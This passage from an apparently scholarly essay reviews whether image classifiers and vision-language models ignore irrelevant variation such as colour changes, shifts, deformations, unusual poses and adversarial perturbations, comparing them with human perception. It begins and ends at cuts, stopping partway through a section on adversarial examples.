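The ordinary network lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on car models when colours were changed, although colour should not matter for identifying a model. Varying the colours in training removed that loss. It also removed nearly all of the loss on flowers and slightly raised accuracy on normal flowers, although colour helps identify a flower's species. This is possibly because the altered copies made a small training set more varied, which could have outweighed losing colour as a clue.

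Lengyel and colleagues did not test people on these images. Wrong colours slow people down too, so a network can be affected by them and still resemble people. But it is hard to judge whether a fall from 67% to 13% on flowers is humanlike until someone measures how much people's accuracy drops.

A preference for shape doesn't guarantee indifference to colour. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) compared versions of ResNet-34 trained in different ways. The version with ordinary training had a shape bias of 0.21 and scored 73.9% on ImageNet, 62.4% in greyscale and 61.8% averaged over ten hue rotations. Adding stylised pictures to the training doubled the shape bias to 0.43 but left the greyscale and hue-rotation scores at about 62%. Training on images altered to fool the network gave the highest shape bias, 0.57, but by far the lowest greyscale score, 49.5%. The researchers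 suggest that a network that can no longer rely on fine texture may rely more on the colour that remains.

They gained some of both by partly training a network to imitate another that had learned from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. The imitating network had a shape bias of 0.38 and scored 64.6% in greyscale and 65.4% under hue rotation, but its accuracy on normal images fell to 69.7%.

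### Networks that keep track of colour

The colour-equivariant networks in the table above are designed to recognise a shape in any colour without discarding the colour. Each filter has copies for other hues. Suppose one copy responds to red, one to green and one to blue. A red pixel of strength 5 produces the responses 5, 0, 0, and a green one produces 0, 5, 0. The responses change places when the colour changes, which is equivariance. Taking the largest response gives 5 in both cases, which is invariance. The network can delay that step until it no longer needs the colour.

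With three copies, the match is exact only for shifts of 120 degrees, and even then there are small errors when a shifted colour falls outside the range a pixel can store. On flowers, accuracy peaked at shifts of −120, 0 and 120 degrees and fell in between.

Lengyel and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits in red, green or blue. The network had to name both the digit and its colour, and some combinations were much rarer than others in training. The equivariant network scored 91.4% and an ordinary one 71.6%. A network that received only grey images could at best guess among the three colours, and it scored 24.2%.

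In a second test, the network had to name only the digit, and each digit had its own typical hue. The researchers varied how widely the actual hues scattered around it. When the scatter was small, the equivariant network did better than a version that discarded most colour information. That version did better once the scatter reached a standard deviation of about 48 degrees. The typical hues were 36 degrees apart, so by then colour was a poor guide to the digit. Whether ignoring colour helped therefore depended on how well colour predicted the category, though the digits and the task stayed the same.

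Keeping colour also preserves information that isn't needed to assign the label. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) reports that a hue-equivariant network was no more accurate than an ordinary one on a standard set of small images, but its internal responses could be used to sort the car images in that set by colour.

A shift in hue can always be undone because hue runs in a circle. Saturation, the vividness of a colour, has a maximum, so some shifts are cut short. If the maximum is 1, raising a saturation of 0.9 by 0.3 gives 1, and then lowering it by 0.3 gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by mapping the saturation range onto a circle, so that every shift can be undone.

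The researchers tested their networks on tissue images from five hospitals, which prepare and record samples differently. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 28.9% of the images. Equivariance to hue barely helped, with an error of 27.5%, but equivariance to saturation, which varied unevenly across the collection, reduced the error to 12.1%. Combining equivariance to hue, saturation and brightness gave an error of 20.0%, worse than saturation alone, perhaps because the researchers kept the number of weights fixed, so each extra symmetry left room for fewer filters. They also warn that colour equivariance can lower accuracy when the colours hardly shift. Even in tissue images, where colour matters a great deal, some colour differences come from the laboratory and are best discounted.

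### Coloured light

A study of robots shows what can go wrong when a network ignores colour instead of discounting the lighting. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In one set of simulated tasks, the SmolVLA model succeeded 89.4% of the time in normal light and never under a coloured spotlight tuned to disrupt it. Training with random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness raised its success under the spotlight to 93.2%.

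The researchers then gave the retrained model grey images, and it scored 90.5%, as well as before. It had coped with coloured light by ignoring colour. They also tested it on a real arm, where it had to pick up either a red ball or a blue one of the same shape. In normal light, the retrained model succeeded in 48.8% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the model without the extra training. In nine out of ten of its failures, the retrained model grasped the wrong ball.

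When Watanabe and colleagues left hue unchanged in training and varied only the other properties, success rose to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. This is closer to what colour constancy achieves, but it doesn't show that the model estimates the lighting and corrects for it. The cameras' automatic white balance may have removed part of the tint, and red and blue are different enough to remain distinguishable under some distortion. However, the model also reached 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight on the harder choice between red and pink. A second model, π0.5, reached only 51.3% on red against blue in normal light after the same training, which the researchers attribute to its earlier training.

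### Blue strawberries

Vision-language models can be asked about colour directly. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced pictures of everyday objects in unlikely colours. The researchers asked a model what colour each object was and picked at random from its five least likely answers. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) used 469 of these pictures, including one of a blue strawberry, to ask models what colour the object in the picture is and what colour such objects usually are. The researchers analysed only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. Their analysis therefore shows that models can distinguish the two colours in some cases, but it does not measure how often they fail.

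*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers scored around 30% on questions about the colours of objects in counterintuitive pictures. The researchers think the models probably register the colours but either attach them to the wrong objects or answer with the colour an object usually has.

A fair test of how a model uses colour must include questions where colour matters and questions where it does not. *ColorBench* (2025) includes both. Some of its questions are about colour itself, while others pair a picture with nine recoloured versions to check whether the model's answer stays the same. A model that always ignored colour would do well on the recoloured pictures but badly on the questions about colour.

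### The coloured digits

A network can come to rely on an irrelevant colour because doing so lowers the training loss, just as it might rely on the grass in photographs of dogs. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to label pictures of green landscapes as cows and sandy ones as camels, and then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

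*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes a simpler version built from handwritten digits. The classifier must tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). A random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that reads every digit's shape perfectly will match the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green. In two training sets of 30,000 images each, red goes with the label "high" and green with the label "low" for 80% and 90% of the images respectively. In the test set, this holds for only 10%.

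Pooling the two training sets gives the following numbers for every 10,000 images.

| | Colour fits the label | Colour does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shape fits the label | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| Shape does not fit | 2,125 | 375 |

Going by colour gives 8,500 correct answers, and going by shape gives 7,500. Combining them doesn't improve accuracy, because when they disagree, colour is right almost twice as often (2,125 times against 1,125). The rule with the fewest training errors therefore always follows colour, and shape can affect only its confidence. On the test set, that rule is right 10% of the time. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) confirms that models trained in the ordinary way rely on colour and fail when the pattern reverses.

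Nothing in the pooled images marks colour as accidental. What would help is knowing which training set each image came from, because colour is 80% reliable in one and 90% in the other, while shape is 75% reliable in both. Arjovsky and colleagues propose looking for features on which the same final classifier is best in every set. In practice, they minimise

Σₑ (Rₑ + λgₑ²),

where Rₑ is the average loss in set e, and gₑ is how steeply that loss would change if one scaled the classifier's scores up or down. The number λ determines how much the second term counts.

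A classifier that gives 85% probability to the answer that colour suggests is overconfident in the first set and underconfident in the second, so rescaling would help in both, but in opposite directions. A classifier that gives 75% to the answer that shape suggests has exactly the right confidence in both sets, so its slope is zero.

| Classifier | Loss, both sets added | Squared slopes, added | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 100 |
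|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.85 | 0.015 | 0.85 | 2.35 |
| Shape | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The classifier relies more on colour than on shape when λ is zero, which is ordinary training, and more on shape when λ is 100. The method doesn't penalise colour itself, so a classifier could still use yellow to tell lemons from limes if it separated them equally well in every training set.

But the method needs training sets in which colour is not equally reliable. If colour had been 85% reliable in both, its slope would also have been zero and the method would have selected colour. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a version of the method works, but only for a special family of linear problems and with enough suitably different training sets.

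The colour invariance that classifiers learn therefore depends on how colours vary in the training images and on whether colour helps predict the labels, rather than being a general rule about objects. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), ordinary training on photographs of house numbers coped well with inverted hues because house numbers already come in many colours. People also learn typical colours from experience, so dependence on experience doesn't by itself distinguish networks from people. The clearer difference is in how well each recognises objects in unfamiliar colours. For cars, a ResNet's ability to do this depended on whether anyone had varied the colours in its training images.

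## Shifts, deformations and unusual poses

Changing a picture's colours leaves every edge and corner in place, but geometric changes move them. Some geometric changes are much harder to ignore than others. The simplest is a shift, which moves every point by the same amount. A smooth deformation moves neighbouring points by slightly different amounts, like stretching a picture printed on rubber. When an animal bends a leg, the leg moves a long way while the rest of the body stays still, and it may cover something that was visible before. Rotation in depth is the hardest to ignore because it reveals surfaces that the original picture did not show.

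### Shifts of one pixel

A single pooling step tolerates only small shifts, because an edge can cross from one window into the next. Many modern networks seem to avoid this problem by averaging each filter's responses over the whole image at the end. If the object moves, the responses should move with it and their average should stay the same.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel and counted how often the top answers of six trained networks changed. With pictures cropped as in training, the answers of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a similar network changed for 5 to 14% of pictures. With pictures shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed on a black background, they changed for 11 to 29%. People can't see the difference between a picture and its shifted copy. The researchers applied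 the same kind of shift to every picture and did not search for shifts that would fool the networks.

The main cause is subsampling. To save computation, most networks keep only some of the responses in certain layers. A layer that keeps the responses at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, for example, will keep a sharp response at position 3 but lose the same response at position 4. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur the responses first, so that each one spreads to its neighbours. The table, adapted from an example by Azulay and Weiss, shows why this is not enough.

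| Step | Spot at position 4 | Total | Spot at position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Every second one kept | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

Blurring keeps the totals equal after subsampling, but the next layer sets small values to zero, which makes the totals differ. Networks need such steps because without them a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. In tests of networks that blur before subsampling, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer for about 15% of the small pictures on black backgrounds.

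The problem also grows with depth. The researchers calculate that the deepest responses in a network called InceptionResNetV2 are 60 pixels apart, so its design guarantees exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600. Classifiers attached to the early layers of such networks changed their answers less than 5% of the time. Those attached to deeper layers did so more often, even though pooling over larger areas should have made their answers more stable.

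Developers train the networks on randomly positioned crops of every picture, but this did not fix the problem. Photographers tend to frame things alike (nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre), so a network can reach a low loss by tolerating shifts only in pictures like these. Shifts almost never changed the answers for pictures that closely resembled the training images, but changed nearly 30% of the answers for the least typical ones. The networks had therefore learned to ignore position only in familiar kinds of picture. A small network with no subsampling was completely shift-invariant and lost little accuracy, but this approach takes too much computation for large images.

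Larger training sets have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut a 224-pixel square from a 256-pixel picture and moved the square by one pixel. This imitates a very slight turn of the camera, which removes a strip of the scene from one side of the picture and adds a new strip on the other. They measured how often a random shift changed the label, and how often at least one one-pixel shift did. They also used each network's internal vectors to find the most similar picture among 1,300 from the same category, and checked whether any one-pixel shift changed the match.

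| Network | Random shift changes the label | Some shift changes the label | Some shift changes the most similar picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

OpenCLIP is a freely available version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned pictures. AFC is a convolutional network designed to guarantee that its output stays the same when a picture is shifted, provided that pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other. Pixels don't re-enter this way in a real camera, so the guarantee does not cover these shifts, but AFC still did best.

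The last column probably makes the networks look less stable than they are. If two pictures are almost equally similar to the original, a tiny change in the vector can swap their order. The labels are a better measure of classification, and DINOv2's labels rarely changed.

Shifman and Weiss also found a simple remedy. Their program scores every possible crop of a picture by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. Two shifted copies usually have the same highest-scoring crop, so the network receives identical input. With DINOv2, this reduced the figure in the last column to about 5%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The network itself is no more tolerant of shifts, because the program removes the shift before the network receives the picture.

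### Smooth deformations

The mathematician Stéphane Mallat has proposed that images can be classified mainly because small, smooth deformations leave their category unchanged. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after someone stretches it slightly, and the same is true of most categories, so a learner that disregards such deformations has far less variation to learn. In 2013 Joan Bruna and Mallat designed a convolutional network by hand so that small deformations would change its output only a little, and it classified images well. They suggested that ordinary networks acquire the same stability through training.

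The results on one-pixel shifts seem to contradict this. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, objected that those experiments had cropped the pictures or made them look unlike the training images. They measured the effect of smooth deformations directly. ("Diffeomorphism" is the mathematical term for a smooth deformation that can be smoothly undone.)

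To deform a picture, they gave each point a random displacement. If u and v are a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, running from 0 to 1, the horizontal displacement is

τ(u, v) = Σ Cᵢⱼ sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

and the vertical displacement has the same form with new random numbers. Each term is a wave, and larger values of i and j give finer ripples. The numbers Cᵢⱼ are drawn at random around zero with variance T/(i² + j²), so fine ripples are usually weaker than broad ones. The setting T controls the strength of the deformation, and a second setting, c, excludes all ripples with i² + j² greater than c². The sines are zero at the borders, which keeps the frame of the picture in place. If T is too large, the picture tears and folds, so the researchers kept to deformations that moved points by about one pixel on average.

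They then compared each deformation with random noise that altered the pixel values by the same total amount. Their measure is

R = median of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / median of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²,

where x is a picture, τx is its deformed copy, η is the noise, and the double bars give the distance between two outputs of the network f. If R is 1, the network is as sensitive to deformation as to noise. If R is 0.01, deformation moves the output only a tenth as far as noise does, because the distances are squared.

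Before training, R was close to 1 in every network, so stability to deformation did not come from the architecture alone. After training, R was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern convolutional networks on four image collections, including ImageNet. The decrease built up from layer to layer and hardly depended on whether the training set included shifted, cropped and mirrored copies of its images, but it required at least about 1,000 training images. A network without convolution became relatively more sensitive to deformation as it trained, and an early convolutional network from 1989 improved on only one of the collections.

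The most striking result concerns accuracy. Petrini and colleagues trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and found that

test error ≈ 0.2 √R.

Suppose a typical deformation moves a network's output by a distance of 0.3 and equally large noise moves it by 1.5. Then R = 0.09/2.25 = 0.04, its square root is 0.2, and the predicted error is 0.04, or 4%. The correlation between the logarithms of R and the error was 0.97.

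If a second network's output also moves by 0.3 under deformation, but by only 0.3 under noise, then R is 1 and the predicted error is 20%. This network is as stable to deformation as the first, but stability alone is a poor guide to accuracy because a network can achieve it by responding weakly to everything.

An accurate classifier has to change its output sharply wherever a small difference separates two categories, which makes it more sensitive to noise. In the experiments, networks became more sensitive to noise as they learned from more images, while their sensitivity to deformation rose in some cases and fell in others. The ratio of deformation sensitivity to noise sensitivity tracks accuracy because it reflects both invariance and selectivity.

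Petrini and colleagues explain how ignoring irrelevant differences might help a network learn relevant ones. Two pictures from different categories may differ slightly in a relevant way and greatly in an irrelevant way. A network that is sensitive to both differences can separate the pictures with a gradual change in output, since they are far apart, but one that ignores the irrelevant difference must change its output steeply along the relevant direction. That steep change also helps separate every other pair of pictures across the same category boundary, so the network has learned more from the same two examples.

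This is some of the best evidence for premise 2, that classifiers learn to ignore irrelevant variation, because it isolates one kind of variation and measures its effect on new pictures. But R is only correlated with accuracy, so making a network more stable might not make it more accurate. The constant 0.2 is specific to CIFAR-10. R also describes a network's typical response, so a low value is compatible with the occasional change of label that Azulay and Weiss found after a shift.

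### Bent and jointed objects

A cat that curls up changes shape far more than these deformations allow. Its parts can also overlap in new ways, so smoothly stretching a picture of the cat uncurled would not produce a picture of it curled up.

Azulay and Weiss describe an otter that changes its posture very slightly between frames of a video. The difference is insignificant to people, but InceptionResNetV2's score for the correct category drops abruptly. A single video can't show how common such failures are, but Azulay and Weiss's mathematics suggests when a network should be able to avoid them. If each part of an animal moves as a block, and each detector responds to something inside one part, such as a paw, then adding up the detector's responses over the whole image gives the same total wherever the paw goes, provided subsampling loses no information.

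A network that worked like this would tolerate bending, but it would also overlook rearranged parts, as many networks did with silhouettes and visual anagrams. To recognise a curled-up cat and still notice a misplaced paw, an observer needs some record of how the parts connect and which joints can bend. Detectors for whole limbs don't solve the problem either, because a leg that swings from the hip changes its angle as well as its position.

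### Familiar objects at unfamiliar angles

Developers can rotate a training photograph, but this doesn't show the network other sides of the object. In 2023 Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny tested 37 networks on objects in unusual poses. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025) report in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* that networks trained on rotated pictures coped well with rotation in the plane of the picture but still had trouble with rotation in depth. Networks did worst when objects were rotated 90 degrees from their usual pose, whatever the axis. Larger training sets generally helped, but even the best network, a large version of EfficientNet, failed on 14.5% of random poses.

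That study did not include people, so Ollikka and colleagues compared people and networks on the same images. They made pictures of 3D computer models of 51 kinds of object, such as a lawn mower and a folding chair, showing each from 180 random angles without a background. For each object, they chose one upright view, one rotated view that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and, where possible, one that it had labelled incorrectly, for a total of 147 images. Each image came with two possible labels, the correct one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had favoured.

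The 24 participants first saw images for 40 milliseconds (half of them) or 150 milliseconds (the other half), followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise, and then chose a label. They then repeated the test with no time limit, taking two seconds per image on average. Guessing would score 50%.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
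| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. The image-only networks scored about 30 percentage points lower on rotated objects, although SWAG had learned from 3.6 billion pictures. The networks recognised the upright versions almost perfectly, so the unfamiliar look of computer-generated images can't explain the drop. Claude 3 Opus could score below 50% because the researchers counted any answer other than one of the two labels as wrong.

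The choice of images somewhat disadvantaged the networks, since EfficientNet had already mislabelled nearly half of the rotated views. But on the rotated views that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, people still scored close to 100% and SWAG only 82%. The participants had also seen the images briefly before the untimed test, but the researchers think this made little difference because the task was so easy without a time limit.

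People who saw the images for 40 milliseconds scored about as well as the image-only networks, but they failed on different images. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the views that EfficientNet had got right and 54.2% on those it had got wrong, despite their different designs and training. People did about equally well on both. All five networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while three of the four people who saw it briefly got it right. The networks correctly labelled some pictures of jellyfish for which most people chose "lampshade". The researchers suggest that people relied on overall structure and the networks on details, which fits the earlier results on global shape. But they base this on a few examples and did not vary structure and detail separately.

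Gemini, a vision-language model, scored close to people on this test, but the result doesn't show how it did so. The computer models of the objects were available online, so Gemini may have been trained on pictures of them. Vision-language models also receive the two labels together with the image and can check each label against it. People could do something similar, but the image-only networks produced scores for their fixed categories.

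### Knowing how far an object has turned

A classifier can label a chair correctly without registering which way it faces, whereas people usually notice both. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models also notice both, using photographs of 73 products on a turntable. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether an object had turned between two photographs 97.9% of the time. When it had to say whether the turn was small, medium or large, it scored 53.1%, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. It did even worse at picking out how an object would look after a given turn, scoring 37.5% compared with 87.2% for people.

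When asked for an exact angle, three models that the researchers examined closely answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time, and they continued to do so without the pictures. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors distinguished small, medium and large turns better than the models' own answers did, so the models contained some information about the angle that they did not use. This result concerns judging rotation rather than recognising rotated objects, so it doesn't show whether newer models would still fail Ollikka's test.

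People aren't always good at such tasks either. In a mental-rotation test from *Spatial-IQ* (2026), people scored 46.4% when they had to imagine a 90-degree turn. The best model scored 40.1% and the worst 3.5%.

### What people might do with extra time

Ollikka's participants scored 69.8% on rotated objects when they had 40 milliseconds, 88.4% when they had 150, and 98.9% when they had unlimited time. A feed-forward network can't use extra time in this way.

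The researchers list several things the brain could be doing. It could be collecting more evidence, since fine details and faint contrasts reach some visual areas later than coarse ones. It could also be sending signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Visual signals travel mostly forwards for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, and flickering noise probably disrupts the feedback that follows. Eye movements and exchanges with other parts of the brain begin to matter only after about 150 milliseconds, so they could help explain the last part of the improvement but not the first.

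Another possibility is mental rotation, in which people imagine turning an object until it matches a familiar view. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of figures made of cubes and asked whether they were the same shape or mirror images. Their response time rose in proportion to the angle between the figures, by about one second for every 60 degrees. In 1985 Pierre Jolicoeur found that tilting sketches of everyday objects had a similar effect on how long people took to name them.

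*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) reports that vision-language models did worst at the rotation angles where people were slowest, with a correlation of −0.88. The models' accuracy fell sharply beyond 75 degrees, while people's fell only modestly. This would be expected if people solve the task in steps that the models lack, but large angles may simply be harder for any observer. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) found that such tasks also became harder with larger rotations for vision transformers, which take no extra steps. The transformers' middle layers did better than their final ones, so some shape information seems to be lost before the output.

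In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had nineteen participants compare cube figures in virtual reality, and later excluded four of them. In one version of the task, participants could turn one figure with a thumbstick, but it disappeared while it was turning. They made only about one turn per pair and usually stopped within 45 degrees of a match. This suggests that people can jump to roughly the right orientation without imagining every angle in between.

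The researchers then built a model with three parts. The first converts a picture into a three-dimensional grid of numbers that the model can rotate. The second converts the grid into a list of directions from each cube to the next, such as up, left or back. The third compares the lists for the two figures and either gives an answer or triggers a quarter or half turn, after which the model tries again. The model scored 96.1% on figures that were not in its training set. People scored 91.1% without the thumbstick and 95.3% with it. A ResNet and a vision transformer trained directly on the task were nearly perfect on their training figures but did no better than chance on new figures rotated in depth.

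However, the model didn't need rotation, since it scored 97.0% when the researchers trained its last part to answer immediately. Rotation helped only when they reduced that part to a single layer, which scored 96.1% with rotation and 86.2% without. The model therefore benefited from its description of the figure, and rotation at most compensated for a simpler decision process. The comparison with ordinary networks is also uneven, because only this model had learned from 201,600 examples of correct cube-by-cube descriptions. Khazoum and colleagues add that psychologists disagree about whether people use mental rotation to recognise everyday objects.

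A related method classifies a picture by trying out several orientations. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits turned by up to 72 degrees either way, in steps of 36. The network learned an operation on its internal vectors that corresponds to one such step, which is a form of equivariance. Given a new picture, it applies the operation different numbers of times and classifies the result closest to its stored examples of upright digits.

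The network can repeat the operation, so it can undo a turn of 144 degrees in four steps, even though its training included no such turn. Its accuracy stayed almost level at all angles, while an ordinary network's dropped steeply outside the training range. The researchers left out the digit 9 to avoid confusion with 6. This shows how extra processing could extend an invariance to new cases, but only on simple images. Dinh and Deny say that nobody has yet made such methods work beyond the training range on large, complex image collections. Their digits are also flat, so turning one never reveals a new surface.

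### Matching shapes across views

An observer can sometimes name a rotated object from one telltale detail, without working out its shape. In *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore asked people and networks to match objects instead of naming them. In the basic task, an observer sees three pictures, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and has to find the different one. Some of the objects were familiar, such as chairs, and others were abstract shapes without names. The study used more than 2,000 sets of pictures and over 500 people.

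On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, people scored 78%. The best network, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%, even though the researchers had trained a small classifier on similar sets to get the most out of its internal vectors. CLIP networks averaged 29%. Making DINOv2 thirteen times larger raised its score only from 32% to 44%. A smaller DINOv2 had done well on the visual anagrams, so a network can be sensitive to how parts are arranged in a flat picture but still poor at recognising a solid shape from a new angle.

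People took longer over harder sets. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second did only about as well as networks. Damage to the brain areas that combine information from successive glances had a similar effect. These findings made it plausible that networks fail because they cannot look again.

But Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, found that a network called VGGT matches people in a single pass. VGGT is a vision transformer trained on sets of pictures of the same scene taken from different places. It learned to work out where each camera had been and how far away each visible point was. It had no built-in rules of geometry and was not trained on the matching test.

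The researchers gave VGGT two of the three pictures at a time. For each pixel, VGGT estimates a distance and how reliable that estimate is. The estimates are usually more reliable when both pictures show the same object, because points in one picture then correspond to points in the other. The researchers therefore counted the picture whose pairings had the lowest reliability as VGGT's answer for the odd one out. VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The version of DINOv2 that supplies VGGT's first layers scored 28.5% by itself when the researchers compared its vectors.

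So a feed-forward network can match shapes across views as well as people can, if it has learned from several views of the same scene. The failures of ordinary classifiers probably result in large part from how they are trained. Training on single labelled photographs does little to make a network learn an object's three-dimensional shape, and a single photograph doesn't show the object's far side. Children see objects from many sides because they walk around them and turn them over in their hands.

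VGGT's extra layers may also do some of what extra time does for people. It has 24 layers after those of DINOv2, and the researchers recorded the layer from which its answer stayed right. The later that layer was, the longer people took, by about 31 milliseconds per layer. The correlation was 0.80, but it compares averages over groups of trials. After the researchers controlled for the network's confidence, a correlation of only 0.16 remained. People also spent three to four seconds on each set and moved their eyes between the pictures, which VGGT cannot do. Bonnen and colleagues accept that the same sets may be difficult for people and VGGT even if the two solve them differently.

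## Tiny changes that fool classifiers and not people

Petrini and colleagues added random noise to pictures. If someone instead calculates which change will most increase a particular classifier's error, a change too small for people to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Computer scientists call the altered image an adversarial example.

Suppose a classifier f labels an image x correctly. An adversarial example is an altered image x + r such that

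f(x + r) ≠ f(x), with |rᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here r lists the change to each colour value, and ε is the largest change allowed. If ε is 4/255, no colour value can change by more than 4 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The definition treats the original label as still correct, which is reasonable only if ε is too small to turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". The researchers picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it, and they succeeded with every image they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although the colour values had changed by only about 0.65% of their range on average. With handwritten digits, changes of about 6%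 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. When random noise made the digits hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly.

Some of the altered images also fooled other networks. A second network misclassified 6.6% of the digits altered to fool one small network, and the first misclassified 20.3% of those altered to fool the second. Somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors in either. Altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different images, so the weakness is not just an accident of one network's training.

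### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes fool deep networks because the networks are too close to linear. Some early explanations had instead blamed extreme nonlinearity, meaning that a network's outputs can bend sharply as its input changes. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and a positive total means "cat".

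An attacker who can move each input by 0.01 raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the score, but all 10,000 changes raise it, so the total increase is 5. If the inputs move up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundred times smaller.

A common formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns such a score into a probability. If the score starts at −2, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 12%. The attack raises the score to 3 and the probability to 95%, while random changes typically leave the probability between 11% and 13%. With only 100 inputs, the same attack would shift the score by 0.05. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so an attacker can add up a great many small changes.

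For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated gradients as in ordinary training, but for the image instead of the weights. Their method works out whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises it. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after each value changed by less than one step of an ordinary image file. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε, another network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The success of such a crude method is evidence for the linear explanation.

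But real networks are not linear even over these short distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more nonlinearity along the path from an image to its adversarial version than along random paths. This refutes the strict form of the explanation, but many small changes can still add up when someone coordinates them, even if the network is not exactly linear.

### The argument against abstraction

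For Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial examples suggested that classifiers do not learn the concepts behind the labels. They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it, which works on natural images but fails on unlikely ones. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A system that has abstracted what makes something a panda ignores differences that have no bearing on whether a thing is a panda.
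2. A change that people cannot see has no bearing on that.
3. Such a change makes the classifier answer "gibbon".
4. So the classifier has not abstracted what makes something a panda.

This is also a problem for Buckner's idea that successive layers bring different views of a chair closer together. Two pictures that look identical to people should certainly end up close together, yet the network gives them different labels.

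Buckner's theory requires tolerance, not perfect invariance, and classifiers tolerate nearly all small changes. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as pockets that random sampling would hardly ever find. But such a pocket seems to exist near almost every image, so the failures are not confined to unusual images. Whether these failures show a lack of abstraction depends on what the classifier is responding to when it fails.

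### Patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenge the second step in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that classifiers respond to faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label.

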